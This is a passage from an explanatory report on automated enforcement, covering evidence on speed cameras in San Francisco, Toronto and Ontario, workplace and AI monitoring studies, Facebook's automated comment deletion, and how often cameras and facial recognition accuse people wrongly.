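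A camera also doesn't have to prevent crashes to count as effective. SFMTA's *Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review* lists three criteria, and each site must meet at least one: a 20% reduction in speeding vehicles, a 20% reduction in repeat offenders, or any reduction in the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed). These are sensible early measures, but after five years the city should be able to report some evidence about injuries.

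Rudick also mentions New York's "super speeders", drivers who ignore their camera fines and keep speeding. Cameras give them little reason to slow down, since drivers who never pay face an expected penalty close to zero. If super speeders cause a large share of the deaths, a city could greatly reduce speeding by other drivers but save fewer lives than one would expect from the drop in speeding.

### Toronto before the ban

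Toronto's evaluation is more informative than San Francisco's because it also measured what happened after the city removed the cameras. From 2020, the city moved 50 mobile cameras among school zones, enforcing at each site for three to six months. By the end of 2022, the cameras had covered 250 sites.

The share of drivers speeding fell from 60% to 43% where the limit was 30 km/h, from 52% to 29% where it was 40 km/h, and from 58% to 36% where it was 50 km/h. The headline 45% reduction comes from a statistical model that adjusts for road type, speed limit, season and part of the city. The drop was largest among the fastest drivers. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, about a later paper on the same program, reports an 88% drop in vehicles going 20 km/h or more over the limit. But the share of speeders did not fall at 36 of the 204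 sites with earlier data.

The first rotation began with a warning period, which helps to separate the effect of the fine from that of the camera and its signs. In 40 km/h zones, speeding fell only from 49% to 45% during the warnings, then to 28% once the city issued tickets. In 30 km/h zones, it did not fall until ticketing began. The fine itself seems to have deterred most drivers, although the very fastest slowed down before anyone had fined them. Schools also closed for the pandemic during the warning period and traffic patterns changed, which makes the comparison less reliable.

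As a check, the city measured speeds at 44 future camera sites in spring 2021, shortly before ticketing began there. Speeding had changed little since the original measurements but fell substantially after ticketing started, so the pandemic or a general change in driving is less likely to explain the drop. The evidence from 85th percentile speeds was weaker, because the change from the spring readings to those with active cameras was not statistically significant.

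When a camera was moved after a few months of enforcement, most of the reduction in speeding soon disappeared. Researchers returned to 39 sites between 28 and 45 days after the cameras were removed. At the sites in 40 km/h zones, speeding had fallen from 48% to 29% while the camera was in place, then risen to 43% after it was removed. The City of Toronto's evaluation describes this as partial persistence, while the later paper, according to SickKids, found that speeding returned to its original level.

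The evaluation could not establish whether the cameras prevented injuries, because too few collisions between vehicles and pedestrians happened near cameras. Such collisions made up only 1.4% of reported collisions in the city.

### Ontario's ban on speed cameras

On 14 November 2025, Ontario ended its cities' power to run speed cameras. Premier Doug Ford had called them a "cash grab" and argued that speed bumps and other road changes slow drivers better. The ban was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing for many people at once. Regression to the mean is not a serious worry here, because the province switched off every municipal speed camera regardless of conditions on any particular street.

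Toronto has published speeds from 104 former camera sites in the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026):

| Speed over the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras on | Share after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

After the camera ban, the share of drivers speeding at all rose from about 20% to 44%, and the 85th percentile speed rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. Speeds increased at 101 of the 104 sites, according to *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (Wilson, 2026). City staff measured speeds with short-term surveys after the ban instead of cameras, but the two methods differed by less than 1 km/h when run at the same time, which is too small to explain the rise. The surveys had no comparison group of sites where cameras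 stayed on.

Headlines about the ban can still mislead. The "nearly 400 per cent" surge is the rise from 0.6% to 2.9% in the table, so 97% of drivers still stayed within 16 km/h of the limit. Wilson (2026) reports in *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%* that the number of vehicles travelling at 60 km/h or more on Parkside Drive was up by more than 500% in July 2026. A large percentage increase in a rare behaviour doesn't mean that most people now drive far above the limit near schools, but it can still matter because the fastest drivers are the most likely to kill someone.

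At six of Ottawa's original camera sites, 16% of drivers kept to the limit before installation and 87% did after four years. One week after the cameras were removed the figure was 62%, and after twelve weeks it was 41%, Global News reports. Drivers seem to have noticed quickly that the cameras were gone and then tested how fast they could go. Compliance was still above its original level, so the habit may have lasted a little longer than at Toronto's temporary sites. The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026) reports that speeding increased in other Ontario municipalities too.

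Fatal collisions in Toronto rose after its speed cameras were removed, but the rise could be due to chance. The city had 25 between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 17 in the same months a year earlier. In the same months of the three years before that, it had 21, 16 and 25, so the highest count with cameras equals the count without them. If the true average stayed at about 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more fatal collisions about 15% of the time. Only two of the latest 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera.

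Such small numbers could easily hide a real effect. If average speeds near the old cameras rose by 3 km/h, the World Health Organization's estimate would imply about 12–15% more fatal collisions there, which nobody could detect in six months from a handful of crashes. The city says it needs a longer period to judge. The ban is strong evidence that cameras reduce speeding, but so far it provides very little evidence about deaths.

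### The revenue objection

Ford's "cash grab" charge is wrong if it means that the cameras don't slow anyone down. A busy road produces many tickets even when a camera works well, so the ticket counts that critics sometimes cite don't prove that drivers ignore the cameras. If 20,000 cars pass in a day and the share speeding badly falls from 11% to 2%, 400 drivers are still speeding badly.

Cities did, however, come to rely on the money. Ottawa's cameras brought in about C$15 million a year, and after the ban the city halved its 2026 capital budget for road safety to C$7.5 million. Toronto had used its fines to pay for school crossing guards, which cost C$31.2 million, and 18 traffic police officers. These are good uses of the money, but they leave a city short of funds if drivers start to obey the law.

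Supporters usually reply that fines should go only to road safety. The law requires San Francisco to spend its fines on the program's costs and street safety projects. In Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025), Rothman, the senior author of the later Toronto paper, says cities can answer the criticism by publishing how they spend the revenue, as Guelph and Niagara Region do. Some programs also make little money. In Britain in 2006–7, only £4 of each £60 penalty remained after the cost of running the cameras, according to Allsop (2010). Allsop also estimated that without the cameras, about 800 more people a year would be killed or seriously injured.

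These replies show that the money need not be wasted, but cities may still be tempted to put cameras where they produce the most fines. A wide road with a low limit may yield thousands of fines from drivers who endanger few people, while a street with a serious injury every year may yield hardly any. Toronto had safeguards against this. It chose sites using speed and collision data, and it put up signs 90 days before enforcement began and kept signs there afterwards, whereas a city that cared only about revenue would hide its cameras. However, Toronto also gave every ward two cameras, which is fair to the wards but won't put each camera where it would prevent the most harm.

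Researchers could directly test whether cities place cameras to prevent injuries or to raise revenue by ranking every eligible street once by past injuries and once by expected fines, then checking which ranking better predicts where the cameras went. Cities could reduce the temptation to choose sites for revenue by leaving the choice to someone who doesn't depend on that money.

Ontario's own solution avoids the problem. The province set aside C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, flashing signs and similar measures. A speed bump slows every car at any hour without accusing any driver of an offence or raising any revenue. Speed bumps are much less suitable for main roads, though, and 38 of the 104 sites that Toronto surveyed had limits of 50 km/h or more. Rothman recommends combining cameras with permanent changes to the road, which seems right given how quickly drivers sped up once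 the cameras were gone.

### Phone and seatbelt cameras

The speed studies offer only indirect evidence about Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras. Researchers can check whether a speed camera works by laying a rubber tube across the road to measure speeds, but no equally simple device can detect a phone in someone's lap. Counting flags or fines instead is risky because the count can rise even when offending falls. In San Francisco, warnings and fines rose in early 2026 while the tubes recorded less speeding, partly because improved cameras were catching a larger share of offenders.

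We therefore cannot tell from Queensland's count of fines alone whether phone use is rising or falling. For a convincing evaluation, researchers would need to have people check a random sample of images from roads with and without enforcement, including images in which the software found nothing. They would then need to track crashes on both sets of roads for several years.

Cameras may also affect the two offences differently. A driver can pick up a phone again a minute after passing a camera, much as Tang's drivers may have sped up once they were out of range. But a driver who fastens a seatbelt because of a camera will probably leave it on for the rest of the trip. Seatbelt cameras could therefore protect people well beyond the camera site, while authorities may need to move phone cameras unpredictably to get the same effect.

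## Whether monitoring at work and moderation online reduce misconduct

Like speed cameras, automated monitoring has reduced misconduct in some workplaces and on some platforms, but not everywhere. Restaurant staff stole less once their managers received software reports of theft. Hospital staff washed their hands more when sensors tracked them, and Facebook users broke the rules less after software deleted one of their comments. But workers under electronic monitoring report slightly more misconduct than other workers, and in one experiment people cheated more when they believed they were being monitored.

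Employers and platforms can punish people faster than a traffic agency can, because they control the job or the account. The people they monitor can also retaliate in more ways than a driver caught by a speed camera, who can do little except slow down or pay the fine. A worker who resents monitoring can arrive late, do the minimum or quit.

### Theft in restaurants

A waiter can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and cancelling the sale in the computer, or by taking an item off a bill the customer has already paid. Restaurant Guard, a program from the technology company NCR, searches sales records for such thefts and sends managers a weekly report on the waiters responsible. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) measured its effect at 392 American restaurants in five chains.

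The restaurants received the software at different times, in an order that depended on the installation team's schedule, not on how much the staff stole. So the researchers could compare the change at a restaurant that had just received it with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all the restaurants at once, such as a busy holiday season. The researchers could also find thefts in sales records from before the managers saw any reports, so they measured theft the same way before and after.

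Detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. These sums are small because the program reports only thefts so blatant that the server has no defence. Such thefts averaged $108 a week per restaurant. NCR in effect set a high threshold, so the program misses a lot of theft but should rarely accuse an honest waiter.

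Revenue rose by far more, $2,975 a week or about 7%. Pierce and colleagues suggest that either servers had been stealing much more than the program detected, or they worked harder to sell more and replace the lost income, since American servers depend heavily on tips. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which suggests better service. A 7% rise is a remarkably large effect for a weekly report, so it deserves more caution than the fall in theft. Still, it is some evidence that servers didn't just switch to tricks the program can't detect, because then the restaurants would have gained very little.

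Most of the improvement came from the same people stealing less. Servers with thefts in their old records were more likely than others to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report, so managers probably hadn't sacked them. Staff stole less once managers were likely to find out, even though managers rarely seem to have fired anyone, which fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

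Some workers may stay honest with much less checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment, which Nagin also worked on, with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company. They phoned people for donations and earned bonuses for reaching pledge targets. The company called some donors back and deducted any pledge it could not confirm. During the experiment, it underreported the number of unconfirmed pledges to employees, so that the checking seemed laxer than it was. Some employees then invented more pledges, but others did not. Monitoring may therefore deter only some employees while exposing all of them to stress and loss of privacy.

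### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hospital staff often follow standard procedures such as hand-washing less than half the time, according to Staats, a professor at the University of North Carolina's business school. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019) studied a radio-based system that tracks whether each staff member washes their hands when they should. The study covered over 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Infection Control Today reports that the system recorded more than 20 million occasions for hand-washing, and that the researchers worked with Proventix, the company that uses the technology.

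Compliance rose sharply at first, then gradually declined while the monitoring was still running. Several units later stopped monitoring individuals, and their compliance fell below what it had been before the system was introduced.

This is worse than what happened on Toronto's roads, where speeding returned roughly to its old level after the city moved a camera. Nurses may have washed their hands partly out of professional habit before the system was installed, then come to do it because they were being tracked, so that they had neither reason once the tracking stopped. But the hospitals didn't choose at random which units would stop using the system. If managers switched it off where they had already lost interest in hand hygiene, compliance might have fallen there anyway.

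Either way, a hospital shouldn't judge an electronic monitoring system by its first few months. It also has to consider the harm from ending the monitoring, which can't be measured in a trial that finishes while the sensors are still on. The researchers warned that individual electronic monitoring "is not a panacea" and has to fit with a hospital's norms, culture and leadership, UCLA Anderson Review reports.

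### The average effect of monitoring at work

Restaurants and hospitals used monitoring to catch one kind of lapse, but much of the other research concerns broader monitoring of how people work, and its results are less encouraging. A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, statistically combined the results of many studies, covering 70 groups of people. It expresses each result as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

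Monitoring had no correlation with performance (−0.01). It was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), a category that includes idling online, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring would account for less than 1% of the differences in misconduct between workers.

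It is also unclear whether the monitoring caused the misconduct. The figure comes from 11 groups, only one of which took part in a laboratory study. An employer with a theft problem has more reason to install monitoring. Workers or their colleagues reported the misconduct, and people may be more willing to do so in some workplaces than in others. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that monitoring makes people behave worse, but better evidence against a large general deterrent effect.

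An early version of another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 groups and found much the same for overall performance (0.05, not clearly different from zero). Monitored people did slightly better at their core tasks (0.11), but they reported more stress (0.19) whatever the purpose of the monitoring.

Ravid and colleagues conclude that monitoring without a stated purpose doesn't improve performance, and that workers have better attitudes when monitoring is more open and less invasive. The claim about purpose is plausible but unproven. Performance had a correlation of 0.16 with monitoring for safety or record-keeping and −0.07 with monitoring without a stated purpose, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Siegel and colleagues found no meaningful difference by purpose.

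Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of hand-washing because, unlike most work, it is "a single, well-defined behavior." That was reasonable, but their average therefore excludes one of the uses of monitoring most likely to succeed.

### Monitoring that backfires

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly. Like the meta-analysis, this survey doesn't establish that monitoring caused the misconduct, because employers may monitor workers who already misbehave.

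The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks, told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The people under surveillance cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues argue that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions, which makes it easier for them to act against their own moral standards.

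Monitored people were less likely to cheat if they felt fairly treated. The researchers influenced this feeling by varying how respectfully the administrator spoke to people and whether they received the cash they had been promised. Thiel and colleagues recommend that employers ask staff what to monitor and let them see their own data. These measures might have the same benefit, but the experiment did not test them.

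People may also misbehave to get even for being monitored. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the work of some of them for mistakes. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. About 10% of the students stole, with or without monitoring, but monitoring made students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. The researchers think the students came late to retaliate for the employer's distrust. An employer who looked only at the quality of the work would have judged monitoring with harsh penalties a success and missed the lateness.

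A worker who wants revenge will presumably harm the employer, whereas one who no longer feels responsible may also neglect people who have done nothing wrong. The hospitals' results fit a lost sense of responsibility a little better than retaliation, since a nurse who stops washing their hands mainly endangers patients.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that monitoring deters people when it targets a specific breach that someone can check and punish. A server who cancels a cash sale knows which act the software may report and how to avoid being reported. Thiel and colleagues similarly accept that shop workers will steal less if they know that a theft caught on camera will get them fired, but think that employers who cannot rely on such direct penalties have to depend on workers' consciences.

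General monitoring is probably less effective because, as with traffic fines, penalties for innocent people reduce the benefit of obeying the rules. The restaurants' software raised the risk for thieves but added little risk for honest servers. By contrast, Thiel and colleagues describe a social-media marketing company in Florida whose software captures each employee's screen every ten minutes and records how long they spend on different activities. An employee who has stopped to think about a difficult problem may look just like one who has stopped working. If both get a warning, the first employee gains little from working conscientiously.

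This explanation goes beyond what the studies tested. None of them randomly assigned workers to specific or general monitoring, and they differ in the kind of job, the penalty and how they measured misconduct. The coin experiment also fits the explanation poorly, because a misidentified coin is a specific, checkable mistake, yet monitoring without harsh penalties did not improve the work. The gradual decline in hand-washing suggests that a clear rule is not enough if managers stop paying attention.

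A large employer could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning some offices to alerts for one offence, such as false expense claims, others to general activity tracking, and the rest to no new monitoring. An audit independent of the software should then measure misconduct in every office, including offences the software doesn't cover.

### When the monitor is an AI system

Most of this research concerns electronic monitoring in general. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) tested whether people respond worse to an AI monitor than to a human one. In one experiment, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom to think of themes for an amusement park. The students believed that either a research assistant or an AI system was monitoring them. After three minutes, the monitor told the students in every group that they weren't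 producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

Students with the supposed AI monitor came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those with the human monitor. When invited to comment on the study, 31% of them criticised the surveillance, against 7% in the human group. The AI monitor was only a Zoom account labelled "AI Technology Feed", so the difference came from what the students believed rather than from anything an AI system did. However, the human monitor, an assistant, had entered the meeting and spoken to students, while the AI account sent a written message. A repeat with 117 people removed these differences between the monitors and still found fewer ideas under the AI monitor, 6.2 against 7.7.

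These experiments had no unmonitored group, so they cannot show whether AI monitoring is worse than no monitoring. Having fewer ideas is also not misconduct. Schlund and Zitek treat it as resistance, but the students could have been discouraged instead. In the repeat experiment, people monitored by AI felt less autonomous, but that feeling didn't explain their lower output.

The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter more. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. People felt less autonomy under the algorithm when the aim was to evaluate them, but the difference disappeared when the aim was to help them improve. This may partly reconcile the study with *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), whose five experiments found that people accept tracking more readily from technology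 alone than from humans, because it feels less judgmental. A private reminder from a machine may be less embarrassing than one from a manager, but not if the machine reports to the manager.

AI evaluation can also change how people work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images each, with a bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. People with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94), but their captions were lower in quality than captions of the same length written for the human grader. They also appeared nearly twice as likely to use outside tools such as ChatGPT, which the researchers inferred mainly from whether they pasted in text.

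Nobody had forbidden pasting, so this was not cheating. But workers who think a machine rewards length have a reason to pad their work, and a productivity score that counts messages or calls could easily produce the same behaviour. Employers will still be tempted to use AI grading because it is so cheap. Almog and colleagues spent $6,480 on human graders but only $11.67 on AI grading, which also took a day of programming.

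It is too early to say that workers generally resist AI managers. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes earlier experiments as contradictory, with some finding higher productivity when workers value an AI system's consistency or expect a human manager to be biased. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that online pieceworkers decide whether to comply or resist partly based on how much they think the system judges them out of context.

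Driver-facing cameras in lorries and delivery vans could be specific or general monitoring. An alert about a phone in the driver's hand concerns one clear breach, but a weekly safety score that mixes phone use with braking, yawning and glances to the side gives the driver much less idea of what to change. To test whether the cameras work, a delivery company could install them in every van but send alerts and scores to managers for only a random half of the drivers. It could then compare phone use, crashes and resignations between the two groups. Counting alerts alone would have the same weakness as counting Queensland's fines.

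### Deleted comments on Facebook

The effect of moderation on online platforms is hard to study. People who post threats differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of deleting a threat, and a randomised trial would mean deliberately leaving some threats online. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided both problems by comparing cases just above and just below a fixed cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

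Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scores each comment from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, the software hides the comment from readers unless they change their settings. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. Suppose the deletion threshold is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is hardly worse than one that scores 0.899, but the software deletes only the first. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold then break the rules less often than people whose comments scored just below it, deletion is the likely cause.

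In practice, the threshold changes only the chance of deletion. Users may report a comment that scores below it, and other systems may spare one that scores above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method:

effect of deletion = jump in later rule-breaking ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and later breaches fall from 0.25 to 0.20 per person. Dividing the 0.05 fall in breaches by the 0.5 rise in the chance of deletion gives 0.1 breaches prevented per deletion.

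The data covered 412 million public comments by adult American users in the summer of 2022. The researchers looked at comments within 0.05 of a threshold and gave more weight to those closest to it. They counted a later breach whenever Facebook hid or deleted another comment.

| Who and when | Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Breaches | 0.23 | −0.12 |
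| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Comments and posts | 13 | −4.6 |
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments, after the deletion | Breaches | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments, after the deletion | Comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |

Deleting first-time offenders' comments roughly halved their breaches over the next week. They also posted less, which would reduce breaches even if nobody had become more civil. Over four weeks, the effect on posting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the reduction in breaches was still 0.19 per person. Users seem to have resumed commenting but made fewer threats.

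Other people in short threads also broke the rules less after a deletion. Deterrence cannot easily explain this, because Facebook gives other users no sign that it has deleted a comment. More likely, the deleted comment was no longer there for them to read and answer in kind. Deletion had no detectable effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behaviour either. This may be because Facebook sent warnings only with deletions. But it also hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, so hidden comments were milder, and the study cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion.

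The results apply only to comments near the threshold. A person who posts an explicit threat with a score of 0.99 may care much less about a warning. Facebook's systems also detected the later breaches, so some of the measured improvement might come from users who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses. Such evasion is less likely to explain the improvement among other people in the thread, who received no warning and had no reason to change their wording. The true effect of deletion may be larger than the measured one, because the researchers could compare deletion only with hiding a comment, not with leaving it fully visible.

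### Warnings, explanations and bans

Facebook combined its warning with a deletion and, for repeat offenders, a 24-hour ban on posting. Deletion with a ban reduced repeat offenders' breaches by 0.28 over four weeks, compared with 0.19 for first-time offenders, who were not banned. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the ban reduced breaches further, and the two groups differed to begin with. The researchers excluded the 24 hours of the ban, when repeat offenders could not post.

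Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit, the discussion site, which found that removing posts and explaining the removals both reduced later rule-breaking. They also note that a sanction may backfire if the user considers it unfair, as Thiel and colleagues found with monitored workers. A platform that wrongly removes lawful posts might therefore provoke some of the behaviour it is trying to prevent.

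A permanent ban prevents breaches on one platform by removing the user, whether or not it changes their behaviour. The user may open another account or move to a site with weaker rules. To measure the ban's full effect, researchers would have to count what banned users post elsewhere, which no single platform can do from its own records.

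## How often machines accuse people wrongly

The share of machine accusations that are wrong ranges from well under one in a thousand to a large majority. About one in 2,300 activations of a group of English motorway cameras was wrong, while police in Athens rejected most of the camera flags they checked. The technology explains some of this difference, and the base rate (how common the offence is among the people checked) explains much of the rest, because even a very accurate machine will flag mostly innocent people if hardly anyone is guilty.

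### Why rare offences produce more false flags

Suppose a million drivers pass a camera and 1% of them are breaking the rule. The system flags 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It produces 9,900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so 67% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the million drivers are breaking the rule, the same system produces about 10 correct flags and 5,000 false ones.

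The general formula is:

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of offenders the system flags, and *f* is the false positive rate. Only the base rate varies in the table.

| Offenders per million drivers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 4,990 | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

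As a rough rule, most flags are false when the rate of offending is lower than the false positive rate. If 10 drivers per million are offenders, then for 90% of its flags to be correct, a system could wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in a million. This makes searching a crowd for a terrorist much harder than searching traffic for drivers on their phones.

The middle row could describe a camera that deters offending. If drivers respond to enforcement and offending falls from 1% to 0.2%, precision drops from 67% to 28%, even though the software is as good as before. An agency that tracked only precision might wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

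A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is therefore not very informative. In the bottom row, a broken camera that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of drivers. A small error rate also adds up for people the machine checks often. Commuters who pass the camera 500 times a year, with a 0.5% chance of a false flag each time, would average two or three false flags a year. In practice, some would get none and others many, since a dark coat that hides a seatbelt one day will probably hide it the next.

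Agencies rarely publish all the numbers in the formula. They usually know how many flags they later rejected or withdrew, but not how many innocent people the machine examined, so most real-world figures measure precision. These figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### Faulty measurements

The English motorway cameras enforce variable speed limits, which change with the traffic and appear on signs above the road. Sometimes there was a slight delay between the camera and the sign. If a sign changed from 50 to 60 mph and the camera kept enforcing the old limit for a few seconds, it could flag a driver doing a lawful 58. The fault could also catch drivers who had not had time to slow down after the limit dropped.

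Variable speed cameras affected by an anomaly activated wrongly about 2,650 times between 2021 and 2025, out of roughly 6 million activations, according to a statement to Parliament by Lightwood, the roads minister (*Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*). That is an error rate of about 0.04%. Not every wrong activation led to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 drivers were wrongly punished for this reason. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) put the rate at fewer than two errors a day. Nearly all of the risk fell on drivers who passed just as the speed limit sign changed.

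A motorist uncovered the fault by challenging a speeding offence on the M5. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the major roads, told the transport department in September 2025, and the public found out in December. The company had known of an issue since January, according to an independent review by Tracey Westall quoted in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026). The fault came from a camera upgrade that began in 2019, so it may have lasted six years before anyone outside the system knew about it. The company is checking records back to 2019, according to the terms of reference in the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways NH speeding enforcement issue*.

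The count may still grow, because in November 2026 the government revealed that tests had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office then revoked the cameras' official approval, so they effectively could not be used to catch speeding drivers (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*).

Ministers also made the share of roads affected look small by counting every country lane. They told Parliament, correctly, that the cameras covered about 0.2% of the roads in England. But the same 154 cameras covered 10% of the country's main road network, according to an answer quoted in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026).

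#### Cancelled fines that may have been deserved

Ireland's state auditor reported that camera defects had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, traces the figure to two fixed cameras. Neither camera seems to have misread anyone's speed, so these were probably not false accusations.

The first camera, on the N17 in County Mayo, lacked a valid calibration certificate. Police revoked all 1,871 notices it produced over 39 operational days, but by then 800 drivers had already paid and received penalty points. According to RTÉ's *Fines, penalty points for speeding on N17 to be revoked*, the operator found the problem in a routine check less than two months after the camera went live. The police and the operator say the camera measured speeds correctly throughout.

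The second camera was on the N25 in County Kilkenny. The Journal's *Gardaí revoke almost 1,000 speeding fines over 'human error'* explains that someone had entered the wrong location into the police computer system. The police revoked 914 speeding notices covering about a month, according to The Irish Times' *Garda revokes more than 900 speed camera fines on stretch of N25* (2025).

Other mass cancellations need the same caution, because counting the cancelled fines as false positives would greatly exaggerate how often speed cameras accuse innocent people. South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million in November 2026 after finding that mobile cameras did not comply with the rules, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). That month, Greece began cancelling thousands of camera fines because officials had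 not completed an administrative requirement, Focus FM's *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026) reports. Cancelling these fines was probably still right, because drivers cannot be expected to trust a measurement that the state has not properly certified.

### Misread images

Detecting phone use by drivers is much harder than detecting speeding. Speed is a single number that radar measures well, but a camera that detects phone use has to recognise an object through the windscreen of a moving car.

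Athens tried out eight AI traffic cameras in 2026. Leaked figures for April and May show about 13,000 flags, of which police had reviewed 5,500 and upheld 400, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*. Some of the rejected flags were for unbelted passengers in front seats that were empty. The software also mistook vapes and other dark objects for phones, and missed seatbelts worn over dark shirts. In another case, a driver who scratched an ear was fined €350 for a phone call, and police cancelled the fine after checking the footage, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*.

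Carscoops gives an approval rate of 3% for these flags, but it divides the 400 upheld flags by all 13,000, which counts every unreviewed flag as a failure. LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»: Καταγγελίες για μεγάλο ποσοστό αστοχίας* (2026) reports complaints of a failure rate of up to 90%, which is about right for the reviewed flags. But 3,800 of the 5,100 rejections were speeding cases that the police had to drop because Greek law did not yet allow fines based on average speed. Without those cases, the police upheld 400 of 1,700 reviewed flags, or about 24%. That is still poor, but several times better than the precision of about 4% that the software in Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras had before human review.

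The Greek government preferred to count accepted objections. By early June it had confirmed 2,453 violations and accepted 52 objections, according to Skai.gr (2026). That is about 2% of the confirmed violations, and most of the accepted objections involved medical emergencies, not misread images. The figure covers fines that had already passed a police check, and it leaves out any driver who pays a wrong fine to avoid the trouble of objecting.

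Misreading an image can do much more harm when the supposed object is a gun. In October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County raised a gun alert about 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating crisps outside after football practice. The school district's security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and asked the school's police officer for help. Armed police made Allen kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and then found a crisp packet.

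One incident is not enough to calculate an error rate, but the low base rate of guns in schools suggests that it was not a freak event. Pupils carry thousands of phones, bottles and snacks past a school's cameras for every gun, so almost any realistically achievable false positive rate will produce more false alarms than real ones. A school might reasonably accept that if someone reviewed the video after each alarm, but it is much harder to accept if armed officers arrive before that review.

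### Matching the wrong person

Facial recognition can link the wrong person to a real offence. Its error rate depends heavily on how police use it, as London and the United States show.

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025), the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Precision was 99.5%, even though only about one face in 1,500 matched the watchlist. It was this high because the system falsely flagged only about one face in 310,000, far below the 1 in 200 of the earlier example.

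Officers near the camera can compare the person with the watchlist photograph, so they usually discover a false alert within minutes, but it can take longer. In February 2024, before the period the report covers, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station after a false match. They held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints.

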